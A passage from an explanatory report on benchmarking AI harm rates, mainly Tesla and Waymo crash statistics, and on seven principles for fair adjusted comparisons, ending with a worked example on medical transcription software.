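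The 10% figure depends heavily on the ratio borrowed from the national study. Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or other restraint deploys, and in the national study airbag crashes were slightly less frequent off freeways than on them. Using that ratio would have put Autopilot 47% ahead of manual driving, but it came from only about nine crashes, so Goodall used a broader category. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that a later Tesla report uses a benchmark for major collisions that is 2.97 times higher off highways, based on Tesla's own manually driven cars. Applied to the earlier data, this ratio would put Autopilot about 19% behind manual driving. Goodall's study is therefore strong evidence that the raw 43% was misleading, but only weak evidence that the true figure was close to 10%.

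Goodall also adjusted for age. About 77% of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were between 40 and 74, compared with 55% of American drivers, and drivers that age crash less often than younger or older ones. Adjusting to the national age distribution raised the reported crash rates by 11%. This matters when comparing Teslas with other cars, which Goodall could not do directly because Tesla's definition of a crash was unclear. It does not affect the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall used the same ages for both.

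### Tesla's current comparisons

In January 2023 Tesla revised its past safety reports and merged manual driving with and without active safety features into one category, as Goodall describes in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). For the first quarter of 2021, the old manual rates had been 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without them. The merged rate was 101.6, which would imply that almost all manual miles were driven without the features, although the cars turn on emergency braking by default at every start. Autopilot's unadjusted advantage over manual driving for that quarter grew from 51% to 79%, mostly because of the new category. Goodall could not determine how Tesla had calculated the merged rate.

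Tesla's current reports cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, another Level 2 system. They separate highways from other roads and again list manual driving with active safety features separately from manual driving without them. They also include an estimated American average. Tesla calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct. Koopman, who has researched the safety of self-driving cars for decades, uses the November 2025 report to show how much the choice of comparison matters. Cars using FSD on highways had a major collision every 8.9 million miles. That is 5.9 times the distance for the American average, but only 1.8 times the distance for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many of the safety features of a new one.

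Comparing Teslas with Teslas on the same class of road removes much of the problem that Goodall found. On this basis, Tesla's *Article 39* reports major collision rates 40% to 69% lower with FSD than with manual driving and active safety features. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and Koopman argues that they probably use it on easier miles. For instance, FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, whereas American regulators require reports if it was active in the 30 seconds before. Researchers told Reuters that figures Tesla had shown to Swedish and Dutch regulators were misleading (Stan 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*).

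Even a perfect comparison would measure a system and its human supervisor together, so it could not show how often the car would crash unsupervised.

### Waymo's benchmarks for road, place and time

Waymo runs robotaxis with no human driver, which engineers classify as Level 4 automation. Its researchers have refined their human benchmark in stages.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with similar human-driven vehicles on the same kinds of roads in the same places. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments or serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent.

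According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, the human rate of fatal crashes across 50 American urban areas is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. Including freeway miles in the benchmark would therefore make a fleet that stays on city streets look worse than it is. On surface streets, Memphis drivers have fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as Boston drivers, so a national average would be far too strict for a fleet in Memphis and far too lenient for one in Boston. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have since produced separate freeway benchmarks.

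*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a 2026 study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, went on to match the time of day and day of the week. States record when crashes happen but not how many miles people drive at each hour, so the study combined state records with traffic data from the company Inrix. It covered 127 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. All four authors work for Waymo, as do at least five of the six people who wrote the study of 56.7 million miles.

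Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. Waymo's cars did a larger share of their driving at night and in dense districts than people do. Human drivers with the same mix of places and times would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average.

To see how much the matching affects the comparison, we can multiply Waymo's crash rate relative to the matched benchmark by 1.41 and by 1.71. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% lower than the matched benchmark, or 18% of it. That is between 0.18 × 1.41 = 25% and 0.18 × 1.71 = 31% of the average driver's rate. The last column of the table gives the result for each outcome.

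| Outcome | Reported difference from matched drivers | 95% confidence interval | Calculated difference from average drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% | −69% to −75% |
| Airbag deployment | −86% | −80% to −93% | −76% to −80% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% | −83% to −86% |

Waymo's cars do much better than people with or without the matching. The effect of the matching looks larger in numbers of crashes than in percentages. Waymo estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than matched drivers would have had. This is an 82% reduction, which implies about 438 crashes for matched drivers and 79 for Waymo's cars. At the average human rate, people would have had only 256 to 311 crashes, so the cars would have avoided 177 to 232. The matching therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of the 359.

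Driving after midnight probably explains only part of the 41% to 71% increase. Waymo reports that people drive 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., and that its fleet drives about four times that share. If the crash rate in those hours were four times the average, raising the overnight share of miles from 1.5% to 6% would raise the expected crash rate by about 14%. Much of the increase must come from the places where the fleet drives and from other hours.

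### The insurance institute's filtered crash reports

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has checked Waymo's record with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used Waymo's published mileage and the crash reports that companies must file with federal regulators. Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped write guidelines for such studies with several Waymo employees.

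The main problem with comparing reported crash rates was that people and driverless-car companies report different crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, sometimes to avoid higher insurance premiums. During the study period, companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

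Researchers can account for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total, or by counting only severe crashes, which people usually report. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to the cars' expensive sensors, which a minor bump can break.

| Stage of filtering, July 2021 to December 2024 | Number remaining |
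|---|---|
| Reports from all companies | 1,692 |
| Distinct incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would or might report | 159 |
| Waymo crashes among these with no human driver | 64 |

Police records supplied the human crashes. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways, which driverless Waymo cars did not use at the time.

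| | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is too uncertain to show that Waymo does worse there. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. The overall human rate weights the cities by how much people drive in each, but weighting them by Waymo's mileage instead changes the 68% only to 67%.

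Filtering the crashes affects the result far more than weighting the cities. Teoh and colleagues started with 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, and then judged which ones people would report. The unfiltered rate is nearly twice the human rate of police-reported crashes. The conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less than people therefore depends on excluding minor incidents, and those incidents could contain mistakes.

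Those mistakes would have to be very common to reverse the result. Waymo would have had 203 crashes at the human rate, and the researchers counted 64. They would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out for Waymo just to match the human rate. Across all companies, reports mentioned some police involvement in 16% of the incidents that the researchers judged not reportable. If that share of Waymo's excluded crashes had counted, its rate would still have been about 44% below the human rate. On the other hand, 39 of the 64 crashes they counted were only "maybe" reportable, and without these Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human rate.

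A separate analysis supports the filtering. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar rule and judged 26.8% of incidents reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 61% lower than the human one. But both methods rely on the companies' own descriptions, and Jang found that these often leave out facts entered elsewhere in the same report, including some airbag deployments.

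The IIHS benchmark also matches Waymo's driving less closely than Waymo's own benchmark does. It covers whole urban areas, so the human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive, and it does not match time of day. About 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, which is consistent with Waymo driving more at night. The advantage Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo does not depend on comparing it with late-night drivers.

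### Empty cars

In the IIHS study, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate, and its rate for all crashes was 68% below. The difference is larger for injury crashes partly because driverless cars often have nobody inside who could be hurt. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes.

Jang estimated the size of this effect for driverless cars from all companies. People were injured in 28% of the driverless cars' more serious crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44% and the gap was 21.8 points, so empty cars explained about 42% of the original gap. This correction is imperfect because cars with passengers may also drive at different times and on different routes.

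Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the purpose of the comparison. An evaluator judging how well the software drives should adjust, because empty cars lower the injury rate without any improvement in the driving. A city estimating how many people robotaxis injure should use the unadjusted rate, because fewer people are at risk when a car is empty. But the city would also need to count the extra traffic, since robotaxis that drive many empty miles between passengers could cause more injuries in total even with a low injury rate per mile.

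Companies other than Waymo do not publish enough mileage data to calculate comparable rates. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes without a human driver in the IIHS data, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate because they had no mileage for Cruise. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that Waymo now claims a 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries over more than 220 million miles, but that researchers still cannot compare it with its competitors.

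### Are drunk drivers part of the difficulty?

Human crash rates are high late at night partly because some drivers are drunk or exhausted. Waymo lists fatigue and impaired driving, along with darkness, among the reasons for the higher rates. Matching on time of day therefore treats some human failings as if they were difficult driving conditions.

Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles during the day. At 2 a.m. sober drivers have 3, because the roads are dark and other people's drunk driving endangers everyone. Drunk drivers have 18, and they drive a fifth of the miles at that hour. The average at 2 a.m. is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 18 = 6. A driverless car with 1.5 crashes per million miles at 2 a.m. could claim any of these results:

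| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Driverless car's crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver in the daytime | 2 | 25% lower |
| Sober driver at 2 a.m. | 3 | 50% lower |
| Average driver at 2 a.m. | 6 | 75% lower |
| Drunk driver at 2 a.m. | 18 | 92% lower |

The increase from 2 to 3 is difficulty in the sense used in earlier sections, because it would affect any driver at that hour. The increase from 3 to 6 comes from how the people in the benchmark behave. Matching on time adjusts for both increases, so the driverless car looks better partly because some of the human drivers had been drinking.

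Crediting the robotaxi with preventing 4.5 crashes per million miles, based on the average driver at 2 a.m., is fair if it replaces a typical selection of late-night drivers. That figure is too low if its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, and too high if they would have taken a taxi with a sober driver. In the taxi case, the robotaxi would prevent 1.5 crashes per million miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as a benchmark. They are a closer substitute for a robotaxi than the general public, although they can also be tired.

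According to Waymo's published estimates, its cars avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of which would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Some of those 189 reflect real hazards and others reflect human drivers who should not have been on the road, but the totals don't show how many fall into each group.

Nor can an analyst simply delete drunk drivers' crashes from the records. In the example, that would leave 2.4 crashes per million miles, which is lower than the true sober rate of 3 because the drunk drivers' miles would still be in the denominator. The correct calculation is

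sober crash rate = (all crashes − drunk drivers' crashes) / (all miles − drunk drivers' miles)

Police often record whether a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody records how many miles drunk people drive without crashing. Roadside breath tests could provide an estimate if police stopped drivers at random.

### Average, attentive and careful drivers

Comparing driverless cars with the average driver is useful for estimating the effect of replacing human driving. Teoh and colleagues point out that this average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it does not show how well a human *could* drive. They consider it legitimate to compare driverless cars with either standard.

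Waymo has built a stricter benchmark, a computer model of a driver who, unlike any real person, is always sober, awake and looking at the danger. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes a test on simulated versions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Once a dangerous situation had developed, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The software also reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver.

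This is better evidence about driving skill than a comparison with the average driver, because the software's sobriety doesn't count in its favour. But Waymo built the model and ran the simulations, and the test covered how well drivers react to danger, not how well they avoid it. In earlier simulations, the software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. Waymo did not compare that caution with the attentive driver's.

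Koopman prefers to compare driverless cars with a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the surroundings. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter article by an advocate of automated driving, uses a crash in Santa Monica to explain the difference. On 23 January 2026, near a school, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a parked vehicle, causing minor injuries. Parents were dropping off their children, several cars were double-parked and a crossing guard was on duty.

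| Benchmark | Question it answers | Question about the Santa Monica crash |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver in the same places and at the same times | Would there be fewer crashes if driverless cars replaced typical human driving? | How often do people hit children in similar conditions, and how badly? |
| Attentive, sober driver | Does the car react at least as well as a person who is paying attention? | Could such a driver have braked sooner after the child appeared? |
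| Careful and competent driver | Does the car behave with the caution that the situation requires? | Would such a driver have slowed down before the child appeared? |

Waymo argued that the crash showed the safety benefit of its software, and its defenders said that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Even if that is true, it does not answer Koopman's objection, because a car that can brake faster than any human could still have approached the school too fast.

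The careful driver is the hardest benchmark to turn into a rate. Two professional drivers may choose different speeds on the same street without either being negligent, and after a crash it is easy to say the car should have gone slower. Changing Lanes warns that companies might respond by avoiding complicated streets, as surgeons may avoid risky patients. It accepts that this is less of a problem for the Santa Monica crash, where the warning signs were obvious beforehand.

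A stricter benchmark can also delay a car that would reduce crashes. Suppose average drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, careful drivers have 2 and a driverless car has 2.5. If a regulator bans the car until it matches the careful drivers, and average drivers cover the miles instead, the delay causes 1.5 extra injury crashes per million miles. Changing Lanes acknowledges this harm but objects that the same argument would permit any car that beats the average, however it behaves around children. It proposes requiring extra caution in places that regulators can specify in advance, such as school zones during drop-off hours, and judging other crashes without treating a bad outcome as proof of fault.

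## Principles for comparing AI error and harm rates

Published guidance on hospital measures, driverless cars, medical devices and language model tests partly covers how to compare AI systems fairly. The seven principles below combine that guidance with conclusions from the cases in earlier sections. They are listed in the order an evaluator would apply them.

| Principle | Covered by published guidance | Inferred from earlier sections |
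|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision that the comparison serves | Stating the purpose before testing | Matching the adjustment to the decision |
| 2. Publish raw rates, counts and exposure for each group | Results by group for medical devices and biometric systems; exposure for driverless cars | Applying both to every kind of AI system |
| 3. Show the adjusted rate beside the raw one | Comparing the two, for hospital measures | Never publishing the adjusted rate alone |
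| 4. Give a reason for each variable before the analysis | A written model of causes, for hospital measures | Recording who could change each variable |
| 5. Measure difficulty independently of the system judged | Keeping test data away from developers | Keeping difficulty labels away from them too |
| 6. Report strata, overlap and other reference populations | Results for subsets and alternative methods, for driverless cars | Reporting overlap and more than one reference population |
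| 7. Set a maximum harm rate that no adjustment can relax | Fixing performance criteria in advance, for medical devices | The maximum itself |

### 1. State the decision

An evaluator who starts with the available data may answer a question that nobody needs answered. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give the example of California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing driverless cars count how often the automation hands over control. California collects the reports to monitor individual companies, not to compare them. The companies choose their own vehicles and routes, so a low count does not show that one company's cars drive better than another's. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that begins with the decision and then specifies the outcome, exposure, conditions and comparison it requires. They have not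 tested this conceptual proposal.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to specify what they are evaluating for before they begin, and to include this in their results. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues' *RAVE Checklist* (2024) makes 15 recommendations for studies that compare the past crash rates of driverless cars with a benchmark. The researchers worked for Waymo, its then competitor Cruise, the insurance institute IIHS, insurers and universities. They consider "Is this system safer than human drivers?" too broad a question because it does not specify the outcome or the drivers. A better question is whether a system has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area.

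The decision also determines what to adjust for. A buyer choosing between systems needs each system's error rate on cases like the buyer's own, so the evaluator should adjust for differences between the vendors' customers. Someone looking for a fault needs separate rates for each group, with no adjustment for anything the developer could fix. A public body that compensates or protects people needs the raw count, because people harmed by a system need help whether or not their cases were hard.

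This principle is hard to apply when people use the same number for several decisions. Medicare uses hospital readmission rates both to inform patients and to determine fines. An evaluator who publishes error rates to help developers find faults cannot stop a newspaper from using them to rank companies.

### 2. Publish raw rates, counts and exposure for each group

Readers who have both the counts and the exposure can check the rates, judge how much could be due to chance, and make their own adjustments. American regulators require companies to report driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ask developers to release both, as their employer, Waymo, already does.

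The RAVE checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, the form Tesla uses. Suppose one car drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

The unit counted also affects the comparison. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Companies count each of their own vehicles that crashes, so a human benchmark that counts crashes is too low. Across the United States, the rate of crashed vehicles is 1.8 times the rate of crashes.

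Guidance on reporting results by group is strongest for medical devices and biometric systems. In a draft from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the labelling of AI-enabled devices explain performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, as well as by clinical site and equipment, with confidence intervals for every estimate. The FDA has listed a final version among its planned guidance. ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024) is an international standard for systems such as face recognition. It covers recognition errors, processing time and failures to capture a usable image. Capture failures matter because if software rejects a photograph as too dark, it never records a missed match for it.

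Guidance for language models is less specific. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations objected that the draft did not sufficiently explain how to test for discrimination, and asked for results by race, sex, disability and other protected traits in areas such as housing, lending and health care. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, describes how organisations can build tests around their own objectives, so an organisation whose objectives don't include equal performance might not report results by group.

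This principle is harder to follow because detailed results can expose private information. A record of every robotaxi trip would reveal where passengers live, so Waymo publishes its mileage as totals for small areas of the map. A hospital with three patients from some group may have to combine several years of results before publishing them.

### 3. Show the adjusted rate beside the raw one

CMS tells developers of hospital measures to document the unadjusted and adjusted results in enough detail for readers to judge whether the adjustment makes a clinically significant difference. The RAVE checklist gives a similar example from an early Waymo study, which compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars with the human rate both with and without a correction for unreported crashes.

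An evaluator should not publish an adjusted rate alone. Neither source states this principle, but a case from San Francisco shows the reason for it. A study that Scanlon and colleagues describe followed a driverless fleet there from early testing to commercial service. The company first tested in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet's mix of streets had an expected human crash rate more than 30% above the county average, so the fleet's raw crash rate could have risen even if the software drove equally well. An adjusted rate would correct for this, but on its own it would hide that the company had moved its passengers to more dangerous streets.

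Some decisions require a single number. Medicare, for example, cannot base a hospital's fine on two different readmission rates, but it can choose which rate to use before it sees the results, and publish both.

### 4. Give a reason for each variable in advance

An evaluator who can try many adjustments may keep the one with the most convenient result. CMS asks developers to set out in advance how each risk factor relates to the outcome. Their documentation should then list every variable they considered and state how much each one they kept contributes to the model.

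More data can increase the temptation to choose a favorable comparison, because a company with hundreds of millions of miles of driving data can divide it in more ways and still get statistically significant results. Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the benchmark, the outcomes to be measured and the method of handling confounders before a fleet has driven many miles, which would also apply to their own employer. Pfohl and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to state their causal assumptions when they report results by group.

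The evaluator should also record who could change each variable, because a reason such as "noise raises the error rate" applies equally to confounders and mediators. Several people may be able to change the same variable, as with the dark photograph at the airport gate.

An analysis plan cannot anticipate everything. Halfway through a speech study, an evaluator may discover that the interviewers in one town used a cassette recorder. Ignoring the recorder would be a mistake, but adding it to the model departs from the plan. The evaluator can reasonably report the planned result first, then the revised one, and explain the change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly asks evaluators who refine a test to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

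### 5. Measure difficulty independently of the system judged

A company that labels its own hard cases can improve its adjusted rate by labelling more of them, much as a hospital can by recording more illness. Published guidance mostly addresses the independence of the test data. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks whether a device's test cases come from different clinical sites than its training cases, and whether the company has kept the test cases from the model's developers. If every photograph of a melanoma in the training data includes a ruler, a model may learn to recognise rulers rather than melanomas, and a test on photographs with the same flaw would not reveal this. The same independence makes sense for difficulty labels, which the evaluator should assign before seeing any system's output.

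Independent labels can still measure the wrong kind of difficulty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* estimated how hard the individual questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, were for 22 language models. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. An evaluator could instead estimate difficulty from the answers of every model except the one being judged. A model's own failures then couldn't make a question seem harder and so excuse its errors, but failures shared by all the models still could.

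Independent evaluators can also lack access to the data they need. Lin and colleagues point out that the company operating a system often has the only detailed records of its use. For instance, an outsider who wants to know how many miles a fleet drove in the rain may have to trust the company's logs. They recommend open methods, outside audits and controlled access to the data.

### 6. Report strata, overlap and other reference populations

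A single adjusted rate can hide the fact that a system does well on easy cases and badly on hard ones. The RAVE checklist encourages researchers to examine subsets, such as crash types and locations, and to explain why they left any out. It also recommends checking how much the results depend on the method. In one Waymo study, about half of the crashes changed the car's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, so the comparison depended heavily on whether it included these minor contacts.

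The checklist is voluntary, and some of its advice is weaker than this principle. It lists correcting for different reporting rules as "required", but correcting for differences in exposure, such as road type, only as "recommended". Work has begun on an international standard that draws on the checklist.

The checklist also requires researchers to favour conservative choices, which means underestimating the driverless car's safety when in doubt. That is sensible when comparing a new technology with human drivers, but not when comparing two vendors, because underestimating one vendor's safety makes the other look better. The evaluator should instead show the results under both choices.

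The choice of reference population matters for language models too. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions, which is what a buyer usually cares about. Two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on all similar questions, because another set of questions might have favoured the other model.

Stratifying by just three traits with four levels each produces 64 strata. With 2,000 cases and a 6% error rate, the average stratum contains about 31 cases and two errors. With so few errors per stratum, the evaluator has to report broader strata and choose a few reference populations in advance, such as each buyer's own case mix. The evaluator should also state which strata contain almost nobody from one group, since adjusted comparisons there are unreliable.

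### 7. Set a maximum harm rate

Adjusting for difficulty can show that a system handles hard cases as well as any competitor, but not that it is safe enough to use on them. Setting a maximum acceptable error or harm rate would address this, and would also help identify failures that every competitor shares. The maximum would apply to each group's unadjusted rate, however hard that group's cases were.

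Published guidance supports this principle only indirectly. In its draft, the FDA expects companies to report performance criteria they specified in advance, but it does not rule out adjusting the results. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish studies of whether driverless cars improve on present-day driving from studies of whether they meet society's expectations, such as driving at least as well as a sober person. Goodall has estimated crash rates for a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver, and a regulator could base a maximum rate on such an estimate.

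To show that a system meets the maximum, an evaluator needs enough exposure. If the true harm rate is r per use, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If each use independently has a small probability r of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harmful events in n uses is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Ruling out a rate above r with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3/r uses without a harmful event. For a maximum of one serious injury per million miles, that is about 3 million miles without a serious injury. Even one injury would increase the distance required, and rarer harms such as deaths can require hundreds of millions of miles.

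Regulators would also have to choose the denominator carefully. A limit on mishandled crisis conversations per million users would reward a chatbot company for turning away people in crisis, whereas a limit on the share of crisis conversations mishandled would not. A strict maximum can also increase harm if it pushes people toward something more dangerous. That may be a reason to set a higher maximum for every company, but it is not a reason to relax the maximum for one company because its users are harder to serve.

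### A one-page report on transcription software

The transcription system from the first section made errors on 7.5% of group 1's recordings and 20% of group 2's. Suppose an independent evaluator compares it, as product P, with a hypothetical competitor, Q. Both products transcribe the same 1,000 new recordings from each group, each by a different speaker, and neither refuses any. The page begins with the choices that the evaluator made before the test:

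- **Decision:** to help hospitals choose transcription software.
- **Street noise:** adjust for it, because customers choose where they record. The evaluator measures it in the same way for every recording.
- **Unfamiliar accent:** do not adjust for it, because developers choose their training data. Speakers report their accent before recording.
- **Maximum harm rate:** 20 recordings per 1,000 with a wrong drug or dose, in each group. A product meets it only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 20.

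The results follow, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | P, group 1 | P, group 2 | Q, group 1 | Q, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings with errors, out of 1,000 | 75 | 200 | 91 | 144 |
| Raw error rate | 7.5% (6.0–9.3) | 20.0% (17.6–22.6) | 9.1% (7.5–11.0) | 14.4% (12.4–16.7) |
| Errors, quiet and familiar accent | 45 of 900 | 20 of 400 | 54 of 900 | 24 of 400 |
| Errors, street noise | 27 of 90 | 60 of 200 | 36 of 90 | 80 of 200 |
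| Errors, unfamiliar accent | 3 of 10 | 120 of 400 | 1 of 10 | 40 of 400 |
| Adjusted rate if 20% of recordings are noisy | 10.2% | 20.0% | 12.8% | 14.4% |
| Adjusted rate if 50% are noisy | 17.6% | 23.8% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Wrong drug or dose, per 1,000 | 6 (3–13) | 35 (25–48) | 8 (4–16) | 10 (5–18) |
| Maximum of 20 per 1,000 | Met | Exceeded | Met | Met |

A buyer would look at the results for the case mix closest to their own. At a hospital where 20% of recordings are noisy, P makes fewer errors for group 1 and Q makes fewer for group 2. Q makes fewer errors overall if more than about a third of the hospital's recordings come from group 2. An ambulance service where half the recordings are noisy would get slightly fewer errors from P even for group 2. But P exceeds the maximum harm rate for group 2, so neither buyer should use it for that group. The ambulance service should test Q on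 its own recordings before using it, because Q handles noise badly and might exceed the maximum harm rate on them.

P's developer would see that 120 of P's 200 errors for group 2 involve the unfamiliar accent. P makes errors on 30% of the recordings with that accent and Q on only 10%, so P's higher rate is avoidable. Matching Q would remove 80 errors and reduce P's raw error rate for group 2 to 12%. Adjusting for accent as well as noise would have hidden this fault. Q's developer would learn that noise is Q's more urgent problem, since P makes fewer errors on the same noisy recordings.

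A regulator would start with the rate of 35 wrong drugs or doses per 1,000 recordings. That rate's whole confidence interval is above the maximum, so the regulator could bar P from hospitals that serve group 2 until its developer fixes the fault. P's developer might reply that group 2's accent is hard to transcribe, but Q stays within the maximum on the same recordings.

Only 10 of group 1's recordings have the unfamiliar accent, and P made errors on three of them. That result is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, so it reveals little about whether P handles the accent equally well in both groups. The test also has no recordings that combine the accent with street noise, and it cannot show how often clinicians notice a wrong dose before it reaches a patient. To find that out, the regulator would need hospitals to report both the number of patients harmed and the number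 of recordings they transcribe.
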